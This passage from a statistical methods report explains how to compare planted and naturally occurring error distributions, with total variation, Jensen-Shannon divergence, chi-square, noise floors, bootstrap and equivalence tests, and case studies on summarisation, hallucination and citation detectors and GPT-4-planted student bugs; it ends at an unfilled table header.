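In the example, the average distribution M is 40% slips, 30% factual errors, 20% omissions and 10% other. The planted set's divergence from M is 0.139 bits and the natural set's is 0.092 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mean of the two, is about 0.116 bits. It is always finite, because each category's share in M is at least half its share in either set. It is also the same whichever set comes first.

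*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) interprets the divergence as the average amount of information that an error's category gives about which set the error was drawn from, when the set is picked by a coin toss. It ranges from 0 bits, when the category gives no information about the set, to 1 bit, when the category always identifies it.

Published values aren't always on the same scale. The example's 0.116 bits becomes 0.080 with natural logarithms, and some researchers report the square root, which is 0.34 for the value in bits. Anyone comparing two studies should check which version each one used.

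### The chi-square test and Cramér's V

The measures so far describe the size of the gap. A chi-square test checks whether a gap that large could plausibly arise by chance if both sets came from the same distribution. In that case, the best estimate of the shared distribution is the average of the two, so each set of 100 should contain about 40 slips, 30 factual errors, 20 omissions and 10 others. For each of the eight counts, the test takes the difference from the expected count, squares it and divides by the expected count:

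chi-square = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The total is about 29.2, of which omissions contribute 22.5. With four categories and two sets, the test has (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, and a value of 29.2 or more about twice in a million comparisons.

Chi-square grows with the number of errors, even if the gap stays the same. Twice as many errors with the same shares would give 58.3. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1, corrects for this. With two sets, it is the square root of chi-square divided by the total number of errors, here √(29.2/200) = 0.38.

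Rahman and colleagues call values of V below 0.1 negligible, below 0.3 small, below 0.5 medium and anything higher large, so the example's gap would be medium. These bands are conventions and don't measure how much a gap matters for a critic. Significance and size also need separate reporting. For one of the seven models in the same study, pass rates on older and newer programming tasks differed significantly when the researchers compared them class by class, but the effect was negligible by their measure of size.

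A significant result doesn't show which categories differ, so researchers often test each one separately. With 14 independent categories and a 5% threshold, they have about an even chance of at least one false alarm. To correct for their many tests, Rahman and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

Chi-square divergence has a similar name but is a different measure. It divides each squared difference by the category's share in one of the two sets, chosen as the reference, so differences count more in categories that are rare in that set. In the example, it is 0.43 with the natural set as the reference and 1.91 with the planted set, where omissions make up only 5%.

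The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked language models to reproduce the distribution of security practitioners' survey answers. The models' distributions looked close to the human one by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most looked far from it by chi-square divergence. The researchers attribute this difference to the models choosing rare answers too often. Part of it may also be due to the researchers using a different formula to convert each measure into a similarity score.

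For planted errors, reporting total variation with the full table of shares is probably most useful. Total variation is easy to interpret, and readers can calculate any other measure from the table and the sample sizes.

### How large a gap chance produces

Two samples from the same distribution will rarely have exactly the same shares. Every measure above except the Jaccard similarity is zero for a perfect match and positive otherwise, so its average when there is no real difference, called the noise floor, is above zero.

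To estimate how much total variation chance alone would produce, suppose both sets of 100 errors come from the average distribution in the example. For a category with share *m* and *n* errors per set, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard deviation of √(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), and its average absolute size is about 0.8 times that. For the four categories, this gives 0.055, 0.052, 0.045 and 0.034. Half their sum, about 0.09, is the total variation expected from chance. The observed 0.30 is well above this, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.10.

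The floor rises with the number of categories and falls as the sets grow. If all categories are equally common, it is roughly:

| Number of categories | 100 errors per set | 400 errors per set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

A total variation distance of 0.25 could be strong evidence of a difference with four categories but no evidence with 20. *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) gives a general upper limit on sampling noise. On average, a sample of *n* errors lies no further than ½√(*k*/*n*) from the distribution it came from, where *k* is the number of categories. Halving this limit takes four times as many errors.

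The floor is lower when a few categories contain most of the errors. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) estimates the sampling error from the sum of the square roots of the shares. This sum is largest when the shares are equal. With four categories and 100 errors per set, the floor is about 0.10 if the shares are equal, but 0.08 if one category has 70% of the errors and the others have 10% each.

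Other measures also come out above zero when there is no real difference. In the example, chance alone would produce a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.011 bits and a Cramér's V of about 0.11. By the bands above, that V would count as small rather than negligible.

Sampling noise alone produces some Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of labels, and this floor normally falls in inverse proportion to the sample size. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015), which samples words from texts, found that the floor falls more slowly when there is a long tail of rare types. A detailed error taxonomy can have a similar tail, and collecting more errors will then reduce the noise less than expected.

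Researchers can also measure how much results from a single source vary. Giarimpampa and colleagues ran each model ten times and found nearly identical answer distributions, so random variation between runs couldn't explain the gap between models and people. A simple version for errors is to split the natural set randomly in half and compare the halves. The gap expected from chance is larger for halves of 50 than for full sets of 100 (about 0.13 instead of 0.09 in the example), so the comparison has to allow for their size.

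### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test shuffles the actual labels to estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce. In the example, a program pools all 200 labels, shuffles them, splits them into two sets of 100 and calculates the total variation distance between the sets. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the observed one. At most about one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a distance of 0.30 or more.

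This works with any measure of the gap, even when some categories are very small. The usual chi-square calculation becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five.

A bootstrap interval shows how precisely the gap has been estimated. The program randomly draws 100 errors with replacement from each set, planted and natural, and recalculates the distance. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the distances form the interval. In the example, the interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

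These intervals tend to be too high, because resampling adds noise to data that already contain some. Almost every resampled distance would be above zero even if the two sets came from the same distribution, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a difference. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* describes how to correct Jensen-Shannon divergence by estimating the bias from the resamples and removing it.

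The program should shuffle or resample whole documents, with all their errors, because errors in the same document often resemble each other. For example, a model may misread a question and repeat the mistake throughout its answer. Suppose the 100 errors in each set come from 20 documents, each with five errors of a single type. Each set then contains only as much information about the distribution as 20 independent errors, and the noise floor rises from 0.09 to about 0.21. Shuffling or resampling individual errors would miss this increase. If each task has both a planted and a natural version, the program should keep the pairs together when resampling and swap labels only within a pair when shuffling.

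*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations, uses a bootstrap that resamples separately within each type of error. This keeps the number of errors of each type fixed, which is useful for measuring how well the tools perform. But the gap between two error distributions would then be the same in every resample, so its bootstrap interval would have no width.

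### What merging and random mislabelling do to the gap

The true divergence between planted and natural errors cannot increase when a researcher merges categories or when annotators make the same kinds of random mistakes on both sets.

The proof for total variation uses T(*i*→*j*), the probability that an error of true type *i* gets the label *j*, and assumes that this probability is the same in both sets. For each true type, the probabilities add up to 1 because every error gets exactly one label. Merging is the special case in which each probability is either 0 or 1.

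Let *d*(*i*) be the planted share of type *i* minus its natural share. After labelling, the difference for label *j* is the sum of T(*i*→*j*) × *d*(*i*) over all types. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the absolute value of this sum is at most the sum of T(*i*→*j*) × |*d*(*i*)|. When these limits are added over all labels, each |*d*(*i*)| has a total weight of 1, so the result is the sum of the original absolute differences. The sum of absolute differences after labelling therefore can't exceed the sum before labelling, and the same holds when both sums are halved.

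This is a special case of the data processing inequality. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) states the inequality for a family of measures that includes total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence and chi-square divergence. The inequality extends to Jensen-Shannon divergence because relabelling the average of two distributions gives the average of the relabelled distributions.

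Merging two categories reduces total variation only when one is more common in the planted set and the other is more common in the natural set. In the example, slips and omissions together make up 55% of the planted set and 65% of the natural set. Their differences of +20 and −30 percentage points partly cancel, so merging them lowers total variation from 0.30 to 0.10. Merging slips with factual errors leaves it at 0.30 because both are more common in the planted set.

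Random mislabelling shrinks every difference between the two sets. Suppose annotators replace 20% of the labels in each set with labels chosen at random, regardless of the true type. Each set's distribution is then 80% of the original plus the same random mixture, which cancels when we subtract one distribution from the other. The distance therefore falls to 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) proves that other measures in the same family also fall to at most 80% of their original value. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in the example falls further, from 0.116 to 0.069 bits.

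Annotators are more likely to confuse certain pairs of categories than to choose at random. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) describes a limit, called Dobrushin's coefficient, on the fraction of the true gap that can remain in this case. The coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of labels that annotators give to errors of any two true types. If it is 0.6, a true gap of 0.30 can appear as at most 0.18. Estimating it requires a sample of errors whose true types are known.

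So a small gap is weak evidence of similarity when the categories are broad or the labels unreliable, while a large gap is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Mislabelling can't widen the gap between the underlying distributions, but in a small sample random mistakes can still widen the observed gap by chance, which merging categories can't do. The p-value, however, can move in either direction. In the example, merging slips with factual errors lowers chi-square slightly, from 29.2 to 28.9, but the test now has only 2 degrees of freedom, so the p-value falls from about 2 in a million to 0.5 in a million and the result looks more significant.

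### Mislabelling that differs between the sets

The guarantee no longer holds if annotators make different mistakes on the two sets. Suppose both sets contain 40% slips, 30% factual errors, 20% omissions and 10% other. The planter's records identify every planted omission, but an annotator mistakes half of the natural omissions for slips. The natural set then appears to have 50% slips and 10% omissions, so the measured distance is 0.10 even though the true distance is zero.

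Other labelling mistakes can hide a real gap. In the original example, if an annotator labelled 20 of the natural omissions as slips and 10 as factual errors, the two sets would match perfectly.

HALLMARK uses different procedures to label planted and natural errors. The benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, some correct and some with errors of 14 types, such as a wrong venue, a slightly altered title or an entirely invented paper. Most of the faulty entries are planted, and the program that created them also set their labels. For 72 false citations from published papers, the researchers had to choose the closest type. Fifteen of these had several faults, and the researchers gave each the hardest type that applied. A different rule for these 15 could change the natural distribution by up to 15/72, or 0.21, in total variation without changing the planted labels.

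The two distributions in HALLMARK differ widely. Entirely invented but plausible papers make up 56% of the real cases (40 of 72), but only about 16% of the faulty entries of the 11 main types in the benchmark's public development set. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.48, against a noise floor of roughly 0.15. The development set includes some real cases, which probably makes the gap look slightly smaller. Much of the gap is deliberate, because Kim and colleagues kept the types roughly balanced so that they could measure performance on each one. They also provide tools for reweighting the results to match other distributions.

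### Testing for similarity

Finding no significant difference between planted and natural errors doesn't show that the two are similar, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a large difference. With only 20 errors per set and the same shares as in the example, the total variation distance is still 0.30, but chi-square falls to 5.8 and the p-value rises to 0.12. Merging categories can also hide a difference. With 100 errors per set and slips merged with omissions, the p-value is 0.29.

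For nine types in their benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared the title length, number of authors and year of planted and real citations. They used Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which check whether two sets of numbers are distributed differently. They found no significant difference in six of the nine types. But each type had only about 5 to 20 real entries, and they warn that "failing to reject a null is not accepting it". They say that showing equivalence would require a different kind of test and a much larger set of real citations.

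The number of faulty fields per citation, which those tests did not cover, differed sharply. Only 13% of the citations planted by rule had more than one faulty field, compared with 79% of the real ones. Citations with several faults were easier to detect. A rule-based checker built alongside the benchmark caught 75% of the citations with one fault and all of those with several. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 88% and 95%.

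An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption. It starts by supposing that the two distributions differ by at least some threshold, and finds them similar only if the data make that implausible. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, describe such a test for two sets of category counts. One of the distances they use is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. In terms of total variation, the procedure is as follows:

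1. Choose the largest distance that would still count as similar, and calculate the observed distance. If it is at or above the threshold, the test can't show similarity.
2. Otherwise, find the two distributions that best fit the data among all pairs exactly at the threshold.
3. Simulate many pairs of samples from these distributions, with the same numbers of errors as the real sets, and calculate the distance between the samples in each pair.
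4. Conclude that the sets are similar if the observed distance is smaller than at least 95% of the simulated ones.

When slips and omissions are merged in the example, the observed distance is 0.10, which is below a threshold of 0.15. But if the true distance were 0.15, roughly one pair of samples in six would have an observed distance of 0.10 or less, which is too many to rule out a true distance of 0.15. The sets are therefore too small to show either a significant difference or similarity. With 500 errors per set and the same shares, the merged distributions would pass the similarity test.

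Passing would still show only that the two sets of labels are similar in the merged categories. The observed distance across the original four categories is 0.30, which would fail at this threshold no matter how many errors the researchers collected, if the shares stayed the same.

In simulations with six categories, Bastian and colleagues found that the test detected similarity more often as the samples grew, as long as the true distance was below the threshold. It was slightly too cautious when a category had exactly the same share in both distributions. Their proof assumes that every category can occur in both sets, so it doesn't cover a planting method that can never produce one of the types of flaw.

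The threshold should depend on what the planted errors are for. By the limit given earlier, if a critic finds between 30% and 90% of the errors of each type, a distance of 0.15 can change its overall detection rate by up to 9 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a rough check but too much for choosing between two critics that perform almost equally well. Researchers should set the threshold before looking at the data, so that they can't choose one just loose enough for their sets to pass.

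## News summaries: rule-made corruptions and the mistakes of summarising models

Goyal and Durrett (2021) ran an early test of the method on computer-written news summaries. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, they planted errors in summaries, collected the errors of real summarising models and sorted both with one taxonomy. They then checked whether detectors trained on the planted errors could find the real ones. The models they studied, such as BART, are several generations old, so their error rates no longer describe current systems. But *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) still cites their result as a reason to train on real model-written summaries, with GPT-4o marking the errors, instead of on summaries with planted errors.

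The study used two collections of news articles. XSum contains BBC articles and uses the first sentence of each as its summary. These summaries mostly use new wording. CNN/Daily Mail summaries are several sentences long and reuse much of the article's text.

### Two ways of planting errors in a summary

The first method, which Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020, changes a correct summary by rule. In one example, the summary says that Apple has been accused of misleading customers over version 3.0 of its new iPad. The rules can:

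- swap a name, so that "iPad" becomes "iPhone"
- swap a number, so that "3.0" becomes "10"
- swap a pronoun, so that "its" becomes "her"
- negate the sentence, so that Apple has not been accused
- add noise, such as a repeated word.

Goyal and Durrett used about 50,000 labelled examples of this kind for each collection.

The second method uses a model that paraphrases sentences and ranks its own candidates. Goyal and Durrett took the tenth-best paraphrase of each summary, assuming it was more likely than the best one to have changed the original meaning, and labelled any new information in it as an error. This gave them 40,000 examples per collection. These errors are closer to semi-natural than to fully planted, because nobody told the model to make a mistake.

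Both methods start from the reference summaries that come with the articles and assume that these are correct, which is a serious problem for XSum.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The taxonomy has three broad categories for errors about entities (names, quantities and dates), events and other noun phrases, and a fourth, residual category for repeated words, bad grammar and text too garbled to classify. Each of the first three is divided into intrinsic errors, which misuse information in the article, and extrinsic errors, which add information the article doesn't contain, making seven categories in all.

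One example article covers an Australian court case over the iPad and mentions a lawyer named Paul Anastassiou and a network operator named Telstra. A summary that refers to "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic entity error, because both halves of the name come from the article. A summary that says Apple held a press conference contains an extrinsic event error, because the article doesn't mention one. A summary that says the lawyer never claimed the device would work fully on the local network contains an intrinsic event error, because the article says this about Apple.

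A detector can identify an intrinsic error by finding a source passage that conflicts with it, but to identify an extrinsic error it must establish that no passage supports the claim.

### How the planted and natural errors differed

Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 XSum summaries by BART and 50 CNN/Daily Mail summaries by ten models, along with errors from both planting methods. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors were intrinsic and concerned events, usually because a model had shortened a sentence or merged two. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

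Neither planting method reproduced these patterns. The two collections also differed so much from each other that a planted set designed to match one would not have matched the other. The published charts show the share of examples containing each error type. One example can contain several types, so total variation distance doesn't apply to the charts directly.

The charts also understate the mismatch, because they group different kinds of errors under the same category. The rules did produce some intrinsic event errors, but almost all of them came from swapping pronouns, while the natural ones came mainly from shortening and merging sentences.

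The reliability of these figures depends partly on how consistently the two researchers labelled errors. Both labelled the same 50 summaries. They agreed 74% of the time on which pieces of text were errors, and when both had marked the same piece, they chose the same category 84% of the time. Together, these rates suggest that the researchers agreed on both questions for only about 62% of the suspected errors. Neither rate is corrected for chance agreement. If two annotators disagree on 16% of the labels, their distributions can differ by up to 0.16 in total variation, even if only the errors that both found are counted.

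Sampling adds more uncertainty. With about 100 errors, a share of 60% has a margin of roughly 10 percentage points either way, and with 50, about 14 points. Even if the planted shares were known exactly, the noise floor for seven equally common categories would be about 0.10 with 100 natural errors and 0.14 with 50.

The study can therefore support its broad findings, such as the difference between XSum and CNN/Daily Mail and the dominance of pronoun swaps among planted event errors, but not conclusions based on a difference of a few points between two bars. The annotators also probably knew which errors were planted, since a sentence like "Apple has been accused over her new iPhone" is easy to recognise.

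### What happened to detectors trained on the planted errors

Goyal and Durrett trained three detectors, all built on the small language model ELECTRA. The first classifies a summary as a whole. The second breaks the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, checks whether the article supports each link, and rejects the summary if any link is unsupported. The third also checks links, but it was trained only on labels for whether the whole summary is correct.

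The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the share of correct summaries accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Guessing gives 50%. Each range covers the three detectors' scores.

| Training data | New planted errors | Real CNN/Daily Mail errors | Real XSum errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made errors | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
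| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 55.9% (best detector) | 66–79% |

Detectors trained on planted errors found such errors almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on real XSum errors. Training on 2,000 human-labelled examples helped far more on XSum than training on 40,000 or 50,000 planted ones, raising the best score to 78.7%. The detector that reached this score judged individual links and was trained on labels for them. The detector that judged whole summaries reached only 65.6% with the same 2,000 examples, so much of the benefit depended on labels showing where the errors were.

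### Do the frequencies explain the drop?

Goyal and Durrett attribute the drop to the difference between the error distributions. If "distribution" means only how often each type of error occurs, the difference can't fully explain the drop.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of intrinsic errors, misses every extrinsic one and accepts 95% of correct summaries. If each faulty XSum summary contains one error and 40% of those errors are intrinsic, the detector will catch 36% of the faulty summaries, for a balanced accuracy of about 65%. The real detectors scored 51–54%. Under these assumptions, missing every extrinsic error would explain only part of the observed drop. The detectors would also have had to do worse on intrinsic errors or reject more correct summaries.

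Faulty reference summaries are a strong alternative explanation. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate by Maynez and colleagues that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain information that is wrong or that the article doesn't support. The planting methods treated every reference summary as correct, so the detectors were trained on thousands of unsupported claims labelled "correct". They would have learned to accept the kind of error that is most common on XSum. The test on new planted errors couldn't reveal this, because it contained the same false labels. Choosing better frequencies for the planted errors wouldn't have fixed the problem.

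Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on human-labelled natural errors from XSum and tested them on CNN/Daily Mail. The best one scored only 55.9%, while a detector trained on planted CNN/Daily Mail errors reached 76.7%, so natural errors from a different collection were worse training material than planted errors from the same one. Within XSum, changing the summarising model made little difference, as leaving a model's summaries out of the training set moved the score on that model by less than three points in either direction.

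Correct summaries also differ between the collections. On CNN/Daily Mail, a correct summary often copies the article, so any departure from its wording is suspicious. On XSum, nearly every summary departs from the article's wording, whether or not it is correct. A detector trained on one collection may therefore have the wrong threshold for the other.

A more direct test would resample the planted errors so that each type occurred as often as it does among the natural errors, retrain the detectors and measure how much of the accuracy loss disappeared. Goyal and Durrett didn't do this, so their study shows a mismatch in error types and a drop in accuracy, but not how much of the drop is due to the mismatch.

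### Converting one taxonomy into another

Goyal and Durrett labelled all their errors themselves. It would take less work to use natural errors that somebody else has already labelled and translate those labels into the planted set's taxonomy. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues tried this kind of translation with four sets of natural errors.

The four sets were XSumFaith (the human labels that Goyal and Durrett had used for XSum), FRANK, CLIFF and Goyal and Durrett's own annotations. The shared taxonomy asks two questions about each error. Is it intrinsic or extrinsic? And does it lie in a noun phrase or in the predicate, meaning the main verb and the words closely tied to it? Errors that take up an entire sentence get two further categories, one intrinsic and one extrinsic. Tang and colleagues converted the old labels as follows:

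| Set | Original labels | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith and CLIFF | Pieces of text marked intrinsic or extrinsic | Predicate error if a program finds a predicate in the marked text, otherwise noun phrase error |
| Goyal and Durrett | The seven categories above | Entity and noun phrase become noun phrase, event becomes predicate, other becomes entire sentence |
| FRANK | Named error types for whole sentences | Entity and "out of article" become extrinsic noun phrase; predicate and grammar become extrinsic predicate; circumstance and coreference become intrinsic noun phrase; the rest become intrinsic predicate |

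The researchers inspected 30 faulty summaries from each of XSumFaith, FRANK and CLIFF and judged the conversion more than 90% accurate. They corrected the conversion of Goyal and Durrett's labels by hand, mostly because an event error can be in either a noun phrase or a predicate.

XSumFaith and FRANK cover the same XSum summaries, so comparing them is an unusually good check on the labels and their conversion. Both sets contain the same errors, and if the labels were perfect and converted perfectly, the error distributions would be identical. Tang and colleagues found that the distributions looked "dramatically different", mainly in the shares of extrinsic noun phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors.

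Two of FRANK's categories were especially hard to map. "Out of article" covers any statement the article doesn't contain, so it can be a noun phrase error or a predicate error. "Entity error" can be intrinsic or extrinsic. The conversion had to map each FRANK category to a single category, so some of the errors were misclassified. FRANK also has no counterpart to the entire-sentence categories.

Suppose, for example, that "out of article" accounts for 40% of the errors in a natural set, and half of these are really predicate errors. Counting all the "out of article" errors as noun phrase errors puts 20% of the set in the wrong category and can create a total variation distance of 0.20 from a planted set with the same errors. The mistake could also hide a real difference if the planted set contained more noun phrase errors than the natural set really has.

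Labels also disagree for reasons other than the conversion. While removing duplicates from their larger collection of nine datasets, Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries with conflicting labels in XSumFaith and FRANK for whether the summary was factually consistent with the article. In other cases, Tang and colleagues disagreed with the original annotators about whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic.

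Comparing planted errors under one taxonomy with natural errors under another therefore requires two baselines, the noise floor and the distance that appears when both taxonomies describe the same errors. A planted–natural gap no larger than the second baseline is not evidence that planted errors differ from natural ones. More data won't lower this baseline, because the taxonomies disagree systematically.

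Goyal and Durrett avoided this problem by labelling everything with the same categories, but their findings about natural errors still depend on their own judgements. They found mostly intrinsic errors on CNN/Daily Mail and wrote that the models rarely invented information. In the datasets that Tang and colleagues pooled, about half of the CNN/Daily Mail errors were extrinsic. Some of this difference may come from the mix of summarising models, and some from FRANK's entity errors, all of which the conversion counts as extrinsic.

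Even the word "extrinsic" has different meanings in different taxonomies. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of summaries by ten language models, uses it only for additions that are also not factual. It calls an addition "benign" if the article doesn't state it but common knowledge or logic supports it. In 21% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst problem was a benign addition. Many of these would count as extrinsic errors under Goyal and Durrett's definition, so a model that adds true background facts can have a higher share of extrinsic errors under their taxonomy than under *FaithBench*'s.

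Borderline cases like these are also hard to label consistently. Krippendorff's alpha in *FaithBench* was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly bad, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class. Belikova and Rykov point out that categories in different hallucination benchmarks map many-to-many. For example, unsupported additions are called "baseless information" in one benchmark and "invented" or "unverifiable" in another.

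### Newer detectors on planted and real hallucinations

Researchers now often ask a language model to plant the errors. *PrefixNLI* (2025) prompts a model for short summaries with a subtle, believable error. One prompt is for a plausible inference that the document doesn't state, and another is for a wrong minor detail such as a date or count. These summaries read better than ones with a swapped pronoun, but the mix of error types still depends on the prompts.

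Several recent studies report high scores on planted hallucinations and low scores on real ones. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested detectors that measure how closely an answer's meaning matches its source documents. The thresholds were set separately for each dataset so that the detector would catch about 95% of the errors, and the comparison was in how many correct answers it flagged by mistake:

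| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Planted by swapping answers between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Natural | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 88% |
| HaluEval | Planted by prompting ChatGPT | 100% |

The WikiBio figure rests on only about 20 correct texts. Sinha counts HaluEval as real, presumably because a language model wrote the answers, but the model was told to write wrong ones. With that label corrected, the hardest dataset in the table is a planted one. The results separate crude errors from subtle ones more clearly than they separate planted errors from natural ones. (The errors in HaluEval aren't impossible to find. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the answers, flagged only 7% of the correct ones, although it caught just 67% of the errors.)

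Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned the small model Mistral-7B as a detector on each of three benchmarks separately. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark of natural errors. Each time, the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of error, so these scores don't measure transfer. They do show that natural errors can be hard to learn even from natural examples.

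Some of the gap comes from differences in dataset size and in the share of faulty answers. HaluEval has about 20,000 examples, against roughly 1,000 for RAGTruth and 3,200 for TRIVIA+. Half of its answers are faulty, compared with about a third in the other two, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Accuracy gives a clearer comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any training for the task, was about equally accurate on HaluEval (81.5%) and RAGTruth (80.6%). The fine-tuned Mistral was more accurate than Claude by 18 points on HaluEval and 7 on RAGTruth, but less accurate by 2 on TRIVIA+. Its larger lead on HaluEval is likely because training taught it to recognise how ChatGPT writes when asked to give a wrong answer.

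*Lost in Speech* (2026) tested for this kind of shortcut in Russian news articles. The researchers trained detectors on correct articles written by people and false ones written by a language model, then had a model rewrite 290 truthful articles without changing any facts. One detector, ReMBERT, flagged 35% of the original truthful articles as false, but all of the rewrites. Another, mDeBERTa, flagged 59% of the rewrites and 89% of the planted falsehoods, so it was responding at least partly to the content. Both detectors performed well on real-world articles, where ReMBERT's F1 was slightly higher than on planted ones (0.82 against 0.79). But the false articles in that test were fakes written by people, which are not natural errors in the sense used here.

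A simple check for shortcuts is to see how well a classifier does without access to the facts. *HALLMARK* describes a classifier that had to spot false citations from only the title length, number of authors and year. It beat always guessing the more common answer by just 4.6 percentage points, so these three features reveal little about whether a citation is false, though other features might reveal more.

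Natural test sets can also make detectors look worse than they would in practice. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the 58% balanced accuracy of the best detector they tested applies to hard cases rather than to summaries in general. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reports 71.9% on the same benchmark with a new prompting method and a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

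Training on planted errors sometimes works. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for false statements in reviews of scientific papers. Its training errors were all planted in reviews for one conference. On 1,161 real reviews from another conference, it found all 20 errors that annotators had identified. It also flagged about 250 (22%) of the reviews without errors, so only about one warning in 14 was right. With only 20 natural errors to test on, the true detection rate could be as low as about 86%.

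Detectors can also transfer poorly when no errors are planted. In a small experiment in *CHORD* (2026), detectors that use a language model's internal activity worked well on the model they were trained on but performed almost at random on other models of similar size. To attribute a drop in performance to planted errors, researchers need to keep the model, the task and the style of the correct examples the same.

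They also need detection rates for each type of error. *HalluGen* (2025), which covers software that restores damaged images, shows why. Its detector, trained on planted errors, had an AUC of 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random faulty image above a random correct one. The AUC dropped to 0.73 on real outputs. If most of the real errors were extrinsic, the mix of error types could explain nearly all of that drop.

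In another case, the mix of types clearly can't explain the drop. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted real and planted errors in long image captions into the same ten types. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, and people marked and corrected its mistakes. A second model then planted errors in the corrected captions, and a third removed any it could spot without seeing the image. The frequencies of the types differed, partly by design. The real errors included 8 about the scene and 1 about the camera, while the planted errors included 86 about the scene and 92 about the camera.

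Despite the filtering, the planted errors were far easier to find. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. Gemini's recall, the share of the erroneous text it marked, fell within every type that the researchers report for both sets. These are some of the types:

| Type of error | Recall on planted errors | Recall on real errors |
|---|---|---|
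| Text in the image | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Material | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spatial relation | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Number | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Gemini's recall was at least 0.55 for every planted type except camera errors, and the real set has only one camera error. A different mix of types therefore can't explain why its overall recall on real errors was only 0.10. Gemini may be especially bad at noticing its own mistakes, but GPT-5.4 did no better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a planted error is a local change to clean text, while a real one depends on how the model wrote the whole caption. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1, so the planted captions could still show which models were better at the task.

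## Programming exercises: bugs made on request and the bugs of students

Programming courses provide many natural errors, because software can record every faulty program that students write. They also need planted errors, because teachers use faulty programs in debugging exercises, tutoring software needs examples before its first students arrive, and privacy rules often keep real submissions out of reach. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could plant bugs in the proportions in which students make them. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study doesn't show what current models can do, but its full table of bug types lets us check how much the answer depends on the number of categories.

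### The student mistakes used as the target

The natural frequencies came from Altadmri and Brown (2015), in *37 Million Compilations*. They used a year of data from more than 250,000 users of BlueJ, a Java editor for beginners. A program searched the code for 18 types of mistake and found about 2.4 million of them. The types belong to three broad classes:

- syntax errors (11 types), such as mismatched brackets
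- type errors (2 types), such as calling a method with the wrong kind of argument
- other semantic errors (5 types), such as a method that can end without returning a value.

The list of 18 error types originated in a survey of educators rather than a sample of student code. It has no category for other errors, which the program ignored.

The target distribution of student mistakes changed very little between two years. *Novice Java Programming Mistakes* (Brown and Altadmri, 2016) later reported combined counts for both years. Subtracting the first year's counts gives the second year's, and the two years' distributions over the 18 types differ by a total variation distance of only about 0.02. Single courses may differ more from one another than these worldwide totals do.

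### What GPT-4 planted

The tasks behind the student data were unknown, so MacNeil's team chose five Java programs and asked GPT-4 to plant bugs in them. The first prompt was open-ended, the second added a list of the 18 types, and the third also included how often each type appeared in the student data. The team requested five bugs at a time and ran each prompt five times per program, which gave 125 outputs per prompt and 375 in all.

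Two coders labelled the results with the 18 types and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.92). GPT-4 often added a comment pointing out its own bug, which may have made the labelling easier. These are the main results, as percentages:

| Type of bug | Students | GPT-4, list and frequencies | GPT-4, list only | GPT-4, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
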